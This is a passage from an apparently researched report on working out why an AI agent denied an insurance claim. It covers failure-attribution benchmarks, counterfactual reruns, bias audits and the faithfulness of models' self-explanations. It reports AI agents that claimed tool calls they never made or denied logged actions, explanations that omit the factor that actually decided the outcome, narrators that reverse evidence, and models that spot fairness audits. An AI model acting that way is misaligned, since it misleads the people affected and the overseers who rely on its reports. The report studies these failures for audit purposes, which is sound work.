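The rows come from different selections of runs, so small differences between them mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where each run changes the score by 3.6 points. Even so, the best methods miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. Two other methods do about as well on average. *BLADE* (2026) reports 57.6% across five collections of failed runs, compared with 52.0% for a model that reads the whole log at once. *Cascade Failure Attribution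 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches 50.0% by filtering out irrelevant detail before a model reads the log.

One difficulty is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The later steps, full of failed attempts to recover, look far more suspicious than the click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*. SOAP first gives each step $i$ a score $S_i$ for how far it departs from the usual pattern of steps, and then passes some of the later steps' scores back:

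$$\text{new score of step } i = S_i + \gamma \cdot \frac{w_{i,i+1} S_{i+1} + \dots + w_{i,T} S_T}{w_{i,i+1} + \dots + w_{i,T}}$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ is the share of attention that a model reading the log gives to step $i$ while it processes step $t$. The last step is $T$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the later steps' scores to pass back to earlier ones. An ordinary-looking step rises in the ranking if unusual steps depend on it. Each failed recovery that referred to the wrong click would raise the click's score.

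Zheng and colleagues also tried to find the failing step from the hidden states of small open-weight models. When they asked Qwen 7B about the short runs one step at a time, it found the failing step in 12.7% of them. A simple classifier trained on the same model's hidden states found it in 47.6%. They conclude that models contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. But the classifier was trained on the benchmark's own labels, so it may partly have learned where labelled errors tended to occur. The hidden states also come from a model that reads the log afterwards, so they aren't evidence of what happened inside the agents that failed.

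### Does the decisive step exist?

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules for naming a step without reading the log. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right in 16% of the short runs, and always naming the last is right in 12% of the long ones, so the better methods clearly do more than guess a position. But on some collections of simulated customer service runs for airlines and shops, always naming the last step is right 67 to 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tried.

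Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed service runs and looked for a step after which the correct outcome was out of reach. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped and handed the customer to a person while the goal was still achievable. By convention, the label for these failures goes to the point where the agent gave up, which tends to be at the end, so the last-step rule often matches it. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only the failures with a confirmed step, the rule fell to near chance. The share of failures with such a step varies widely, and it was 87.4% in one set of telephone-support runs. An investigator should therefore check whether any single step caused a failure before asking which one did.

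A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the problem by using deliberately caused failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step and kept only the 12,326 runs that then failed. The labels are therefore based on where the error was inserted rather than on someone's reading of the run. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the inserted errors leave traces in the two text systems in the benchmark that record the agents' reasoning. A simple word-counting classifier picked the faulty step in 95 to 100% of cases, using the reasoning from one step at a time and nothing else from the run.

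In one of these systems, ALFAgent, the reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models fine-tuned on its labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, and they lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in some reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so they were not relying on this cue.

Those untrained models did rely on the agent's reasoning. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs when it could see the reasoning, and the other two models did about as well. All three scored 42 to 46 points lower without it, so Who&When Pro results may not carry over to logs like the insurer's. The drop may be smaller on other benchmarks, because the error inserted in this one often shows in the reasoning text, as when an agent says a book is ready to be put away before it has found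 one.

These methods start from a known failure, but the insurer's run on the denied claim ended normally, and no benchmark of failures covers such a case. If the policy does exclude the leak, the denial was correct and there is no failure to locate, even if the agent denied the claim because of the note.

### Attribution compared with a diagnosis from the log

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) appear to reject attribution for agents altogether. They write in the abstract that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably to diagnose execution-level failures in agentic trajectories". They recommend having a language model inspect the log instead. If they were right about attribution in general, most of the methods above would be a waste of effort, so what they tested matters.

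For the diagnosis, GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline-service runs by o4-mini and 33 web-research runs by GPT-4.1, without being told which had succeeded. For each run it flagged which of six requirements the agent had broken, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the state of the task. In the airline runs, it flagged poor state tracking in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes. Runs with that flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

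For the comparison with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six binary flags. They trained a small statistical model to predict success from the flags and used SHAP to measure how much each flag contributed to the predictions. Intent alignment contributed most (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and correct tool use (0.415).

The researchers applied this attribution to summaries of whole runs after discarding the individual steps, so it could not have shown which step went wrong. They acknowledge that the scores explain their small model's predictions and not the failure of a particular run. Their negative finding therefore does not apply to methods that remove, reveal or compute gradients for the steps themselves, none of which they tried.

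The case for the checklist is also weaker than it looks. Nobody compared GPT-5's flags with known causes of failure, and GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful airline runs than in failed ones. The percentages for state tracking imply 16 flagged runs among 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's overview of the same 50 runs counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Chaduvula and colleagues say their evidence is mainly correlational and depends on complete logs. The logs held actions, tool calls, results and recorded state, but presumably not o4-mini's hidden reasoning, since OpenAI does not release it.

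Liu and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because they tested their stand-in gradients and the large models on the same questions about the same logs. The gradients did better at finding policy rules and earlier failures, while the large model that simply read the log did better at tracing values. The insurer could use both, since each costs little compared with a dispute. But reading the log, like the claims manager's check of the denial letter, can show only that the clause fits the report, not whether the agent relied on it.

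## Would the decision change if a fact were different?

The log of the denied water-damage claim doesn't show whether the insurer would have paid without the note about earlier claims. The insurer can find out more by rerunning the claim without the note. In a rerun, the agent reasons again, makes its own searches and reaches a new decision, so the result can also reflect the note's indirect effect through those searches. An ablation score doesn't include this effect because it measures how probable the recorded output remains when text is removed.

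### Running the claim again

1. Use the model version, instructions and settings of the original run.
2. Restart the agent just before the fact entered its context, and feed back the recorded results of all earlier steps.
3. Change the one fact and let the agent continue, answering its tool calls from the log where it asks for the same things.
4. Repeat this many times, and do as many runs with nothing changed.
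5. Compare how often each set of runs ends in a denial.

Measuring an event's total effect requires restarting the agent from before the event. The note was in the context from the beginning, so the agent has to start from the beginning. Removing the note only from the final model call would measure what Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call a direct effect in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

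The unchanged runs are necessary because the agent might decide differently the second time even if no fact changes. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs by three agent systems on 200 tasks and repeated each one with the temperature at zero, which should remove most of the randomness. A plain rerun reproduced the original failure only 67.97% of the time. Their replay system, SymTrace, raised this to 80.78%. It restarts the agents and gives them the recorded model replies and tool results up to a chosen point, stopping if a request doesn't match the log.

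An analysis by the company Thinking Machines, summarised by Willison (2025), found that identical requests get different answers mainly because the provider's servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are.

### How many runs are enough?

Each run draws one of the hidden reasoning traces the agent might have written, so the share of denials over many runs estimates the average denial rate across all possible traces. The agent's actions can differ a good deal between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs.

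Suppose the agent denies the claim in 45 of 50 runs with the note and in 15 of 50 without it. The rates are 0.90 and 0.30, and the difference is 0.60. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.08$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.45 to 0.75. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Detecting a small effect takes far more runs. When both rates are near one half, narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side takes about 770 runs of each version.

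The formula fails when the observed rate is 0 or 100%. If all 50 runs end in a denial, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Wilson interval for such rates. In this case, that interval runs from 93 to 100%.

### When the changed run leaves the log

Without the note, the agent might ask the customer for photographs. It didn't do so in the original run, so the log contains no reply to give it. The insurer could let the agent use live tools from then on, as SymTrace does after the change. But a live database may have changed since the decision, and some tools have side effects, such as one that sets a claim's status. If that tool were live, the experiment could change the customer's claim dozens of times. Shah uses mock tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. However, someone has to invent a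 mock tool's reply, and the content of the invented photographs may determine the agent's decision.

Stopping there and counting "asked for photographs" as a separate outcome is often cleaner. Discarding those runs would distort the result. If 10 of the 50 runs without the note ended that way, leaving them out would raise the denial rate from 0.30 (15/50) to 0.375 (15/40). The insurer should decide how to count such runs before it sees the results.

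Restoring the agent's environment can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and replaced the agent with a fixed program. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference. The final outcome was the same throughout, so the error may have been harmless here, but comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed it.

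The insurer's unchanged runs provide a rough check of this kind. If 45 of 50 end in a denial, the recorded denial was typical. If only 2 do, either the recorded denial was rare or the reconstruction is missing something.

The model that made the decision may no longer be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave six months' notice that several dated versions of GPT-4 would shut down on 26 March 2026, and the standard interface rejects requests for a model after its shutdown. A name can also come to refer to a different model. In October 2026, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", which points to the newest model in ChatGPT, so a log that contains only this name does not identify the model that made the decision.

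A newer model is a poor substitute for the one that made the decision because it may treat the same fact differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the version it used.

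### Changes that make no sense

Removing the note leaves an ordinary claim, but other changes can make the file contradict itself. If the insurer replaces "slow leak" with "burst pipe" in the plumber's report while the customer's message still describes a stain that spread for weeks, the agent may deny the claim because the inconsistency looks like fraud. The insurer therefore has to change everything that depends on the fact and nothing else.

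*InsClaimBench* (2026) does this systematically for 3,780 motor, property and health claims. A language model rewrites the facts behind one judgement to reverse the correct answer, leaving unrelated facts alone. Rules written by claims experts then determine which later judgements and payments should change. When a change should have reversed a broader judgement, such as whether the policy covered the loss, the six models tested failed to update it in 29 to 40% of cases where they had judged the original claim correctly. If the insurer's agent still denied the claim after the plumber's finding was consistently changed to "burst pipe", the rerun would show that the finding made little difference to the agent, though it could still be relevant under the policy.

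### What the reruns imply about the recorded denial

The rates of 0.90 and 0.30 describe how the system tends to treat this claim. The customer wants to know about the one run that occurred, and the rates only narrow the range of possible answers.

Imagine fixing every random draw in a run and replaying it with and without the note. Out of 100 sets of draws, 90 lead to a denial with the note and 30 without it. At most 30 of the 90 denials would have happened anyway, so the note made the difference in at least 60. At least 20 would have happened anyway, because only 10 sets of draws lead to payment with the note, and these can account for at most 10 of the 30 denials without it. The note therefore made the difference in 60 to 70 of the 90 denials:

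$$\frac{0.60}{0.90} \approx 0.67 \;\le\; P(\text{paid without the note} \mid \text{denied with it}) \;\le\; \frac{0.70}{0.90} \approx 0.78$$

Here "paid" means any outcome other than denial. The range is calculated as if the two rates were exact, so accounting for sampling error would widen it. The insurer could honestly tell the customer that the note probably made the difference, but more reruns of this kind could not establish that with certainty.

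Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction between claims about a tendency and claims about a single run. To support a claim about a tendency, reruns need only produce outcomes at the same rates as the original system. A claim about a single run requires exact replay, in which the same random draws give the same continuation, and hosted models may not allow this. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed does replay exactly. Even then, removing the note changes the probability of every later token, so the same draws soon select different words and the two runs diverge, a problem Shah leaves unsolved.

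### Testing a suspected cause of failure

Developers still rarely use the same kind of experiment to find out why an agent failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected causes of failure in teams of agents. It splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task and uses a language model to identify a likely mistake in each. It then edits the suspect plan or instruction and reruns the agents three times from that point. *DoVer* counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, partly confirmed if at least two carry out the edit and get noticeably further, and refuted if at least two carry out the edit without getting further.

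| Tasks | Suspicions tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Reruns confirmed only about a sixth of the suspected causes on the harder tasks, which is a good reason to distrust an untested diagnosis. In one refuted case, a web-browsing agent was thought to have failed because it hadn't found a file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edit. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool to do it.

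Some of the confirmations may be due to luck. Ma and colleagues compared their method with methods that revise the work at the end of a run, but not with a plain restart from the same step. If an agent succeeds on a restart 20% of the time, a useless edit will pass the two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time. The rule in *CausalFlow* (2026) is more exposed to luck because it counts a step as responsible if any one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. With five replacements and the same 20% chance, a harmless step would be blamed 67% of the time.

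In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) account for chance by continuing the agent five times from a replacement action and five times from the original. The score is the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 models at choosing a repair scored 51.3 percentage points, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. They also delete free text from the replacement action, since a model could otherwise use it to fix a failure by giving the agent a plan. They caution that an effective repair need not identify the original cause. In the insurer's case, deleting clause 4.2 might also lead to payment, but that would not rule out the note as a cause of the denial.

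Shah's method can find the step where a decision was settled without changing any fact. It has the agent redo one step and continue from there many times, then repeats this for the next step. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step will seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. If restarts before the policy search sometimes led to payment and restarts after it never did, the denial would have been settled at the search. So far, Shah has tested the method only on small artificial examples with known answers.

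### Factors that no single log reveals

The customer's name is in every log, but no single log gives any sign that it affects the decision. Rerunning one claim under another name would rarely help, because an effect of two percentage points would take thousands of runs to detect and might be specific to that claim. Auditors instead run many cases, each under two different names, and compare the decisions within each pair.

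Gao and colleagues built 24,024 such pairs from real job postings and asked each model for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers, checks whether such a split could be chance:

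$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

This number would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. The preference is almost certainly real, but changing the name did not change the decision for most applicants, and nobody could have detected the preference from a single log.

In the November 2026 audit *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) completed 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions each, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. Each résumé's work history, education and skills stayed the same across versions. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82%, although the female version of an individual résumé sometimes received the higher estimate.

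However, the versions also differed in how they described the person. A woman might be "understanding" where a man was "technical". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five newer models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured. The models also identified obvious audits. When one profile appeared side by side under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time and, when asked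 the request's purpose, usually called it a fairness test. An insurer should therefore submit each version separately, as an ordinary claim.

All these audits test factors that somebody already suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) have a language model read sample cases, propose factors that might matter, and write paired versions of each case. A second check, which discards flawed pairs, removed 42% of the proposed factors. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence said they belonged to a minority religion instead of a majority one, and it seldom cited religion as a reason. The method also found 85% of the secret biases that the researchers planted in another model. It can find only factors that the language model proposes, so an insurer should add its own candidates,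 including the stored notes.

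## Can a model explain the decision in words, and do readers notice errors?

Reruns of the denied water-damage claim give the insurer two denial rates, but a customer who asks why the claim failed wants an answer in words. The insurer could ask the agent to explain the decision afterwards, have it record a reason with each tool call, or have another model turn the logs and attribution scores into prose. All three methods produce fluent text that may contain errors readers don't notice.

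### Asking the model afterwards

Suppose the insurer asks the agent the next morning, "Why did you deny this claim?" Software puts the log and the question into the context, and the model writes an answer, known as a *self-report*. The model can't remember the decision as a human claims handler might, because its weights did not change when it handled the claim. Unless the insurer kept the encrypted reasoning and can send it back, the log is the model's only record of the decision.

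The model can work out from the log that the plumber found a slow leak, that clause 4.2 excludes slow leaks, and that the clause was therefore probably the reason for the decision. Anyone else reading the log would infer the same, even if the decision had actually been based on the note about earlier claims. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that such a report is not introspection, since another model or a person could draw the same conclusion from the transcript.

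The model may still have one advantage over other readers. When it processes an identical copy of the log, it computes much the same hidden states as it did the first time, apart from the effects of any missing reasoning. If those states reflect how the note affected the decision, the model might be able to report it. Researchers call this *privileged access*. The insurer would lose this advantage if it gave the model a summary of the log or asked a newer model instead.

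### Stated reasons and measured effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether the reasons a model gives match the facts that change its answers. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in a question and writes new versions, each with one fact changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
3. For each fact, the researchers measure how far the change shifts the answers and how often the explanations treat that fact as a reason.
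4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, where 1 is a perfect match.

The shift in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed question and the answers to the original:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_y P_{\text{changed}}(y)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{changed}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers. The table applies this to the denied claim, with "deny" and "approve" as the only possible answers. The probabilities are the invented ones used earlier, and the figures for the explanations are also invented.

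| Fact removed | Probability of "deny" without it | Effect | Explanations that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Clause | 0.60 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Report | 0.75 | 0.09 | 90% |

The correlation is −0.95, so the explanations name the facts in nearly the reverse order of their importance. A correlation over three facts is unreliable. Matton and colleagues get steadier estimates by combining information across all the questions in a dataset.

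In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned skills, character and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

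On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores fell to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for GPT-4o on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86. In one medical question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

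When the GPT models explained their answers to the bias questions, they consistently cited what people were doing and left out who they were, regardless of which had changed the answer. This should worry the insurer, because an agent with the same habit would always cite the clause and leave out the note, even when the note had changed the decision.

All three models are now old. They also generated their explanations while working towards an answer, whereas the insurer's agent would be explaining a decision already on record and so would have a conclusion to justify.

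### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

The best recent evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model receives, for example, a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

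$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Each $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. For instance, a rise from 70 to 80% is a gain of one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37%, so the explanations contained usable information. They helped least with moral dilemmas (6%) and most with diabetes diagnosis (43%).

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and this difference is unlikely to be chance. But the replacements, which were written from only the question and the answer, provided about nine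 tenths of the benefit. For most of the models, some of the remaining tenth may have come from their reasoning traces, though the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason first, also had a small advantage.

Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

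In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access. They had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in models' responses, edit the prompts and measure what changed. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. The researchers then trained two small models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Both became much better at predicting their own behaviour, but each learned to predict the other's just as well. A model that could consult its own internal state should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

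The two results are compatible if the advantage is real but small, or if it appears only in larger models. Other work supports each side. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models needed significantly less data to learn to explain themselves than other models needed to learn to explain them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden states without changing the visible text, and the model's reports changed accordingly, which shows that reports can depend on information that readers of the transcript don't have.

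*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions how much models' reports about their own internal states reveal. In one well-known test, researchers label sentences according to a model's hidden states, and the model has to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier, given only the input words, did as well as the model. In another test, researchers insert a concept into the model's hidden states, and the model has to detect the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as tampering too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. The original test used Claude models that Singh and colleagues could not access and that might do better.

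A similar reversal happened with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), researchers first reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but later work showed that it was judging by the sentence's style. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

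A self-report is an easy way for the insurer to get hypotheses. If the agent writes that two earlier claims made it look harder for an exclusion, that is a useful hypothesis, because nothing in the denial letter would suggest it to a reader. If the agent names only the clause, the insurer learns very little, since it would probably get that answer whether or not the note mattered. Either way, the insurer can test the answer with reruns. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, at $1 to $2, although an agent's long log would cost more to rerun than their prompts did.

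### A reason field in every tool call

The insurer could also collect reasons while the agent works. Tzolov (2025), in *Explainable AI Agents*, describes a feature of Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, that adds fields to a tool's description. In one field, the model gives its step-by-step reasoning for calling the tool and what it expects to happen. When the model calls the tool, the software removes and saves this reasoning, then passes the remaining arguments to the tool, so the tool needs no changes. In Tzolov's example, a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam. The model calls a weather tool with the city's name and adds that it needs the current weather to recommend clothing.

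The main benefit is that the reason is recorded before the search result arrives. The agent searched the policy at step 4 of the log, before it had received clause 4.2, so a reason recorded with that search could not have been adjusted to fit the clause. The same query might come with "Check whether the policy covers slow leaks" or "Third claim in two years, look for an exclusion", and these reasons would point to quite different decisions. The insurer also keeps the recorded reason even if the provider withholds the reasoning trace.

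The order of the fields within a call matters as well. In Tzolov's example the model writes "Amsterdam" before it writes its reason. If the insurer's agent fills in the claim's status in the same order, the probability of the call is

$$P(\text{“denied”} \mid c)\; P(\text{reason} \mid c, \text{“denied”})$$

The reason cannot have influenced the status, because the model had already written "denied". Putting the reason first changes this to

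$$P(\text{reason} \mid c)\; P(\text{“denied”} \mid c, \text{reason})$$

When the reason is written before the decision, it can affect the decision. An insurer that runs its own model can test whether it does by editing the reason and letting the model continue. But the agent may have decided on a denial in its hidden reasoning before it began the tool call, and the reason would then justify a decision already made. Requiring the reason first may also change some decisions, so the insurer should compare denial rates with and without the reason field.

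The reason is still a self-report, no matter how early the model writes it. A model that leaves gender out of its explanation of a hiring choice could leave the note out of this field too. If the agent must also label each call as a lookup or a change to a record, software can block a "lookup" that would alter a claim's status, but it has no comparable way to check why the agent looked something up.

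Reason fields can also create evidence that causes problems in later decisions. Tzolov's example has another field for insights to remember in future conversations, and the application stores these in the agent's memory. The note in the denied claim could have started as one of these insights, written during an unrelated request.

Agents have claimed to use tools they never called and denied actions that appear in the log, so the insurer should check any account of events against the log. A contradiction is good evidence that the account is wrong, but an account that matches the log may still give the wrong reason for the decision.

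### Having a second model describe the evidence

A second model can write the explanation from attribution scores instead of the agent's own account, so it only has to put the measurements into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often models make errors when they do this. They took 400 people whom a conventional statistical model had turned down for credit, promotion or law school, or assigned to remedial classes. Five language models received each person's details, the three factors with the largest SHAP scores and the direction of each factor's influence, and wrote an explanation in the form of a letter. The table shows the percentage of statements that were correct.

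| Narrator | Person's details | Direction of influence | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

An error in direction means that people read that something counted against them when it helped, or the reverse. Since each explanation covers three factors, Claude's rate of 1.4% means that up to about 4 in 100 letters contain such an error. For GPT-4o mini, at least 29 in 100 letters do.

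Most of these errors sounded sensible. In 86% of them, the narrator presented a favourable factor as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, the statistical model had counted one to five years of work experience in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, associating longer experience with stability. When all of a student's top factors were favourable, two of the language models invented a weakness. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class included "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

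The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men, because more women than men had one to five years of experience. Some narrators also mentioned facts that played no part in the decision. When a student's file described their health as bad, GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 44% of explanations, although its instructions stated that the statistical model had not used health.

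The same could happen when a narrator model explains the denied claim. The scores would put the note first, but the file contains a slow leak and an exclusion for slow leaks, so the model might list the exclusion first because it looks like the obvious reason for the denial.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit-scoring system that uses phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, to explain decisions. The prompt contained only the top four factors with their directions, a few related lists and the applicant's profile, along with instructions to avoid jargon and numerals. Despite these careful instructions, phi-2 reversed the direction of three of the four factors in the case they audited. One case with such a weak model can't establish an error rate, but the paper rightly concludes that somebody has to check the text after the model has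 written it.

That check can be largely automatic. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts each factor's value, direction and rank from the finished text. The system compares these with the SHAP table, and another model then gives the narrator corrections to make. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar extraction step for their measurements, and it made no errors on 94 of the 100 explanations they checked by hand.

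The narrator should not check its own explanations. In the tool by Eidt and Feldhus, a single model wrote the explanations, picked out the statements to check and judged the ones that were too abstract to compare directly with the scores. Eidt and Feldhus limit the risk with fixed rules and direct comparisons where possible, but the model can still miss its own mistakes. These checks also compare the explanation only with the scores. If leave-one-out gives the clause a score of zero because an FAQ page repeats it, a narrator that reports the scores accurately will write that the clause did not matter.

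Fluent rewriting can also remove useful information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same kind of prediction test as Mayne and colleagues, on questions about Wikipedia passages. A fixed template that quoted the highest-scoring sentence improved the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. The improvement was about 2 points when GPT-4o mini turned the selected evidence into a smooth sentence, and 3 to 4 points with explanations that the models wrote after answering. A quoted sentence may help partly by pointing the predictor to the right part of the passage, so the test doesn't purely measure insight into the model. Still, the insurer would do well to quote the note and the clause next to their scores and keep the surrounding prose short.

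Putting a model's internal signals into words has not so far helped predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that describe a model's hidden states in words, and none improved its guesses about which edits would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but with one of the tools, they included the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed.

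### How readers respond

Readers might catch these errors if they checked, but citations seem to reassure them even when they don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Some of those who saw citations were given links from other people's questions, which had nothing to do with the answer.

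People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links more still. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The effect was small. The reported statistics imply that the number of citations accounts for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The statistical test also treats ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

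Even the relevant links were post-rationalizations, because the software searched Google for matching pages only after ChatGPT had finished the answer. Readers could not tell this from the page.

People moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. They trusted these answers less, but checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. Answers with random links that people had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people who checked an irrelevant link did not trust the answer more than one with no citations, but they did not clearly trust it less either.

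Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a similar pattern in a much larger setting, where people compared two AI answers to their own question and voted for the better one. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes and checked the citations in about 800 conversations. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer went with winning:

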